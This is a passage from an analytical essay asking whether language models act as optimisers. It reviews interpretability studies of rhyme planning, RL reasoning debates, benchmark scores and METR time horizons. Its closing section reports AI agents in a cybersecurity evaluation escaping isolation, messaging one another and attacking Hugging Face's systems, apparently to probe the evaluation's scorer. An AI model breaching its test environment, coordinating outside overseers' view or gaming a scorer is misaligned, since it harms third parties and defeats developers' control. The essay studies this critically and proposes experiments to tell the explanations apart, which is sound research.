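Language models handle a far wider range of tasks than game-playing networks, so they are a better guide to advanced capability. Researchers have looked for optimisation in the computation that produces a single word, in written reasoning and repeated attempts, and in the behaviour of AI agents on long tasks.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or choose one first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

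To see how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers used a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. Some of the features that contributed to "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At that point, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

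The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break. The model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words before it, replacing the comparison with "a powerful". They tried steering the model towards "green" at each position in the prompt, and it worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

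This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes represents a future word and uses it to choose earlier ones. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had improvised the others or their method had missed the features.

The same study shows the model using learned responses for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it searched.

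### Planning in some tasks and improvising in others

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea of planning into a test with two conditions. A feature counts as planning for a later word if:

- the feature promotes that word directly;
- suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output.

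If a feature promotes the word but matters only just before the word appears, the model is improvising.

They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step.

They also ran the test on 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. One problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers:

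T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) ÷ 6.

Just before the model wrote the first bracket of this formula, a feature was already promoting the 2 in (n + 2). With that feature suppressed, the model started a different kind of program, which failed the tests.

The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the pyramid problem it had two competing plans, and it reached the right formula when the researchers suppressed the wrong one. This suggests that further training helps the model choose better between plans it can already form. However, the comparison favours the tuned model, because the researchers used only problems that the tuned model had solved.

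### Whether the words prepare for the rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also influences the words leading up to that word. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" needs both, because the choice of "an" depends on the noun.

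Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models were better at planning one word ahead. The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the planned noun made the right article less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong one.

The result for rhyming couplets was less impressive. In the larger models, certain features that become active towards the end of the second line cause the model to retrieve the sound from the end of the first. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words did, so the models did little to prepare for the rhyme even though they had information about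 its sound.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a stronger conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, they averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines. They then took the difference between the averages for two families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single position near the end of a first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme could change too, as when a line ending "where true joy will sing" became one ending "bathed in a golden light".

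Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete the rest. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line did favour the rhyme. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in models with one billion or more parameters.

A change in the rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. Altering the activations at the end of the first line is rather like changing that line's last word. A model that wrote the second line without planning, and used the first line's sound only to choose the final word, would also switch to the new rhyme. The second line's earlier words are better evidence, but the two studies' findings on them partly conflict.

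In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strong steering at the line break usually affected only the next word. In one set, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

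Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since these models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is compatible with much of what Maar and colleagues found, because the small models may keep information about the rhyme at the last word of the first line rather than at the line break. But it counts against assuming that every model plans rhymes as Haiku does.

These studies support look-ahead inside some language models, usually over a few words. The evidence for an explicit optimiser is weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both candidates for the rhyme, but nobody has found a representation of an objective that scores them. The model could instead retrieve several rhyming words by learned association and write the most strongly activated one.

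There is even less evidence of the general-purpose search that Wentworth and Ruthenis describe. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and think models pick up planning piecemeal, starting where it most reduces their training error. They add that ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the mistake has no further consequences. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it might reward planning more. The largest commercial models have had much more of this training than the small open ones, so they may plan further ahead, but outside researchers can't inspect their internals to check.

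### How repeated attempts become a search

A language model's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can compute before each token, but not how many solutions it can write. Suppose a program uses a language model to generate 100 solutions to a programming problem, runs tests on each and returns one that passes. The program and the model together are an explicit optimiser, with the solutions as candidates and passing the tests as the objective, even if the model wrote every solution using only learned rules.

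If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts. Pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of problems, where k is the number of attempts per problem. It equals the success rate of a search that generates k answers and selects one using a checker that never makes a mistake.

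Real checkers make mistakes. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, then about half the answers it accepts are wrong. More attempts won't improve that proportion. So repeated sampling helps most in programming and formal mathematics, where checks are reliable, and much less in judging a business plan.

A model can do a similar search within one long piece of written reasoning, without a separate program. It proposes a method, finds a problem and tries something else. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics competition problem whose solutions fall into two overlapping families. The base model missed the overlap, but after reinforcement learning the model checked for it in its written reasoning and got the right answer.

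### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In the reinforcement learning used to train most reasoning models, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it quicker at finding answers it could already find.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained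 version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 60% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 3.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model still solves only A. Yue and colleagues think training narrows what a model can do in roughly this way, by making it favour the kinds of solution that have earned rewards.

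A base model with hundreds of attempts might also reach some right answers by luck. This matters for the AIME, an American mathematics competition used in several of these studies, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For a given problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some rare successes. They checked 25 hard problems that the base model had solved on an easier mathematics benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. In programming, lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass the unit tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

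*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that an attempt should count only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this standard, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This weakens the evidence from mathematics, where a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, but it doesn't explain the results in programming.

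Both sides can accept one limit on reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that such methods can't make progress on a problem if the base model never produces a right answer, because there is then nothing to reward. Since a language model in principle gives every possible text some probability, "never" in practice means "not within the number of attempts that anyone makes".

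Training on easier problems can get round this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving small steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would give it only a 0.1% chance of success. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem in 12% of attempts. It would then be accurate to say either that training only made the right steps more likely or that the model has gained an ability.

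The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. The paper tests this by looking for problems that a model cannot solve in a large number of attempts before training but can solve in the same number afterwards. This is a sensible practical test, but the result depends on how many attempts the researchers allow.

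### A few decisions that change the whole answer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the choices that make the difference. They used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems. Its success rate with one attempt on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They first tested whether making likely answers even likelier would have the same effect as reinforcement learning. They raised the probability of each possible response to the fourth power, so a response that had been twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Reinforcement learning must therefore do more than favour responses that were already probable under the base model. This is expected because training rewards correct answers, and the most probable answer to a hard problem is often wrong.

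Next, the researchers generated text with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the success rate to 18.4% and achieved 90.5% of the full gain. Some of the gain came from the first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its success rate to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the effect of the later replacements.

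The change was larger than the 4% figure suggests. The trained model had to run at every step to find where the two models disagreed, and each borrowed token influenced all the text that followed. Responses in the mixed condition averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Still, the base model seems to have already had most of the ability to carry out a solution, and training improved a small number of decisions about how to proceed. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model had lost some useful variety.

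In Millidge's terms, this training is largely amortised optimisation. A program generates and checks attempts during training, and the model learns to produce in one attempt what might otherwise take many. Because this moves some of the search into training, the finished model needs less outside search to reach the same success rate, which supports the case for learned responses. But the trained model also writes about twice as much as the base model. This gives it room to check its work and change direction, so some of the search may now take place in its written reasoning.

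All this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models, and mostly from problems whose answers a program can check. It doesn't show how much new ability reinforcement learning produces in the largest models.

### When a general model overtakes a search program

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In February 2026 a system by Johan Land, built to search explicitly for solutions, scored 72.9%. In July OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

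This shows that a score above 90% doesn't need Land's search program, but it may still involve search. A general model that reasons in writing can propose a rule, test it on the example grids, find a mismatch and try another rule. That search may be longer than the one in a purpose-built program. The comparison also changes both the method and the underlying model, since Land could use only models that existed in February.

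The game experiments avoided this problem by testing the same network with and without search. The equivalent for ARC-AGI-2 would be to test GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual reasoning, with strict limits on the length of its reasoning, and with no reasoning. If its score hardly changed, learned responses inside the network would probably explain the result. If its score fell sharply, the model would need the written reasoning to perform as well as it does, but researchers would still have to read that reasoning to see whether the model compared alternatives or followed a single line of thought.

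### Longer tasks and Soares's prediction

Soares expected AI systems to show more of what he calls "wanting" as they became better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR notes that a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are not long enough.

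A model with a 16-hour horizon is also unreliable on 16-hour tasks, since it completes only half of them. If, for illustration, it were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, it would complete 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours and 99% of those that take about 14 minutes. It would complete only about one in a thousand tasks of 160 hours, roughly a month of work. It would almost certainly fail at a year-long project such as the factory unless something outside the model caught its mistakes.

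Even so, the increase allows a test of Soares's account that was not possible in 2023. He explained the apparent lack of wants in language models by saying that they couldn't yet do long tasks. That explanation is much harder to apply to a model that can often do two days of a skilled person's work. He would have been wrong if such models gave up at the first obstacle.

Language models' success on long technical tasks suggests that they can keep working towards a goal after setbacks, since such tasks usually involve failed attempts and unexpected errors. This supports the view that they are optimisers in the behavioural sense, at least within a task.

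But a time horizon does not measure persistence directly. A task can be long because it contains many familiar steps, and a model could complete it without meeting a new kind of obstacle. A better test would keep task length fixed and vary only the obstacles. Soares's claim is also nearly true by definition, as he accepts.

Turner's forecast that AI would write good novels while remaining tool-like is harder to judge. METR's time horizons can't settle it, because success at technical tasks shows little about the ability to write novels. Testing the forecast fairly would require the blind comparison he described and judges who agree on what counts as tool-like.

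More broadly, Turner expected most agency to come from programs that prompt a model in a loop. This is partly right, since a model can't work for hours unless a program keeps running it and lets it act. But if a newer model completes much longer tasks in much the same loop, its persistence must also depend on what it has learned. The behavioural evidence therefore applies to the model and the program together, as it did with the manager who asked for advice every morning.

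### Persistence beyond the assignment

An incident in July 2026 is a more direct example of persistence. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

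The agents went beyond the limits of their test environment while still working on something connected with their assignment. One would expect this of a behavioural optimiser that treats a boundary as another obstacle. It is stronger evidence for Soares's warning than a time horizon is, because the behaviour went against the developers' intentions.

It is still one incident, and people investigated it because something had gone wrong. The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Agents that exchange messages can copy one another, so 700 participants are not 700 independent cases, and about 500 agents did not take part. The evaluation concerned cybersecurity, so breaking into systems was also close to the agents' assigned work, and some of them may have extended a familiar pattern of action without comparing it with alternatives. The incident is therefore weak evidence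 about explicit optimisers unless the records show agents weighing several plans by their likely results.

It is also unclear whether the agents' goal came from the task or from training. If it came from the task, an agent trying to do well in a particular evaluation would have a reason to find out how the scorer works, but might stop investigating it once the evaluation ends. Training might instead have given the agents a general tendency to seek high scores in every task. Christiano expected a tendency of this kind, in short tasks as well as long ones.

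Experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give similar agents assignments with no scorer, or tell them that the score doesn't count, and see whether they still look for a scorer. They could also change the instructions halfway through a task. An agent whose goal comes from the prompt should switch to the new goal, while an agent with a lasting goal should keep returning to the old one when it can. Even if these tests show only which description of a goal best fits an agent's behaviour, that description would help predict what the agent will do on its next assignment, particularly if it also fits behaviour on tasks unlike those used to find it.
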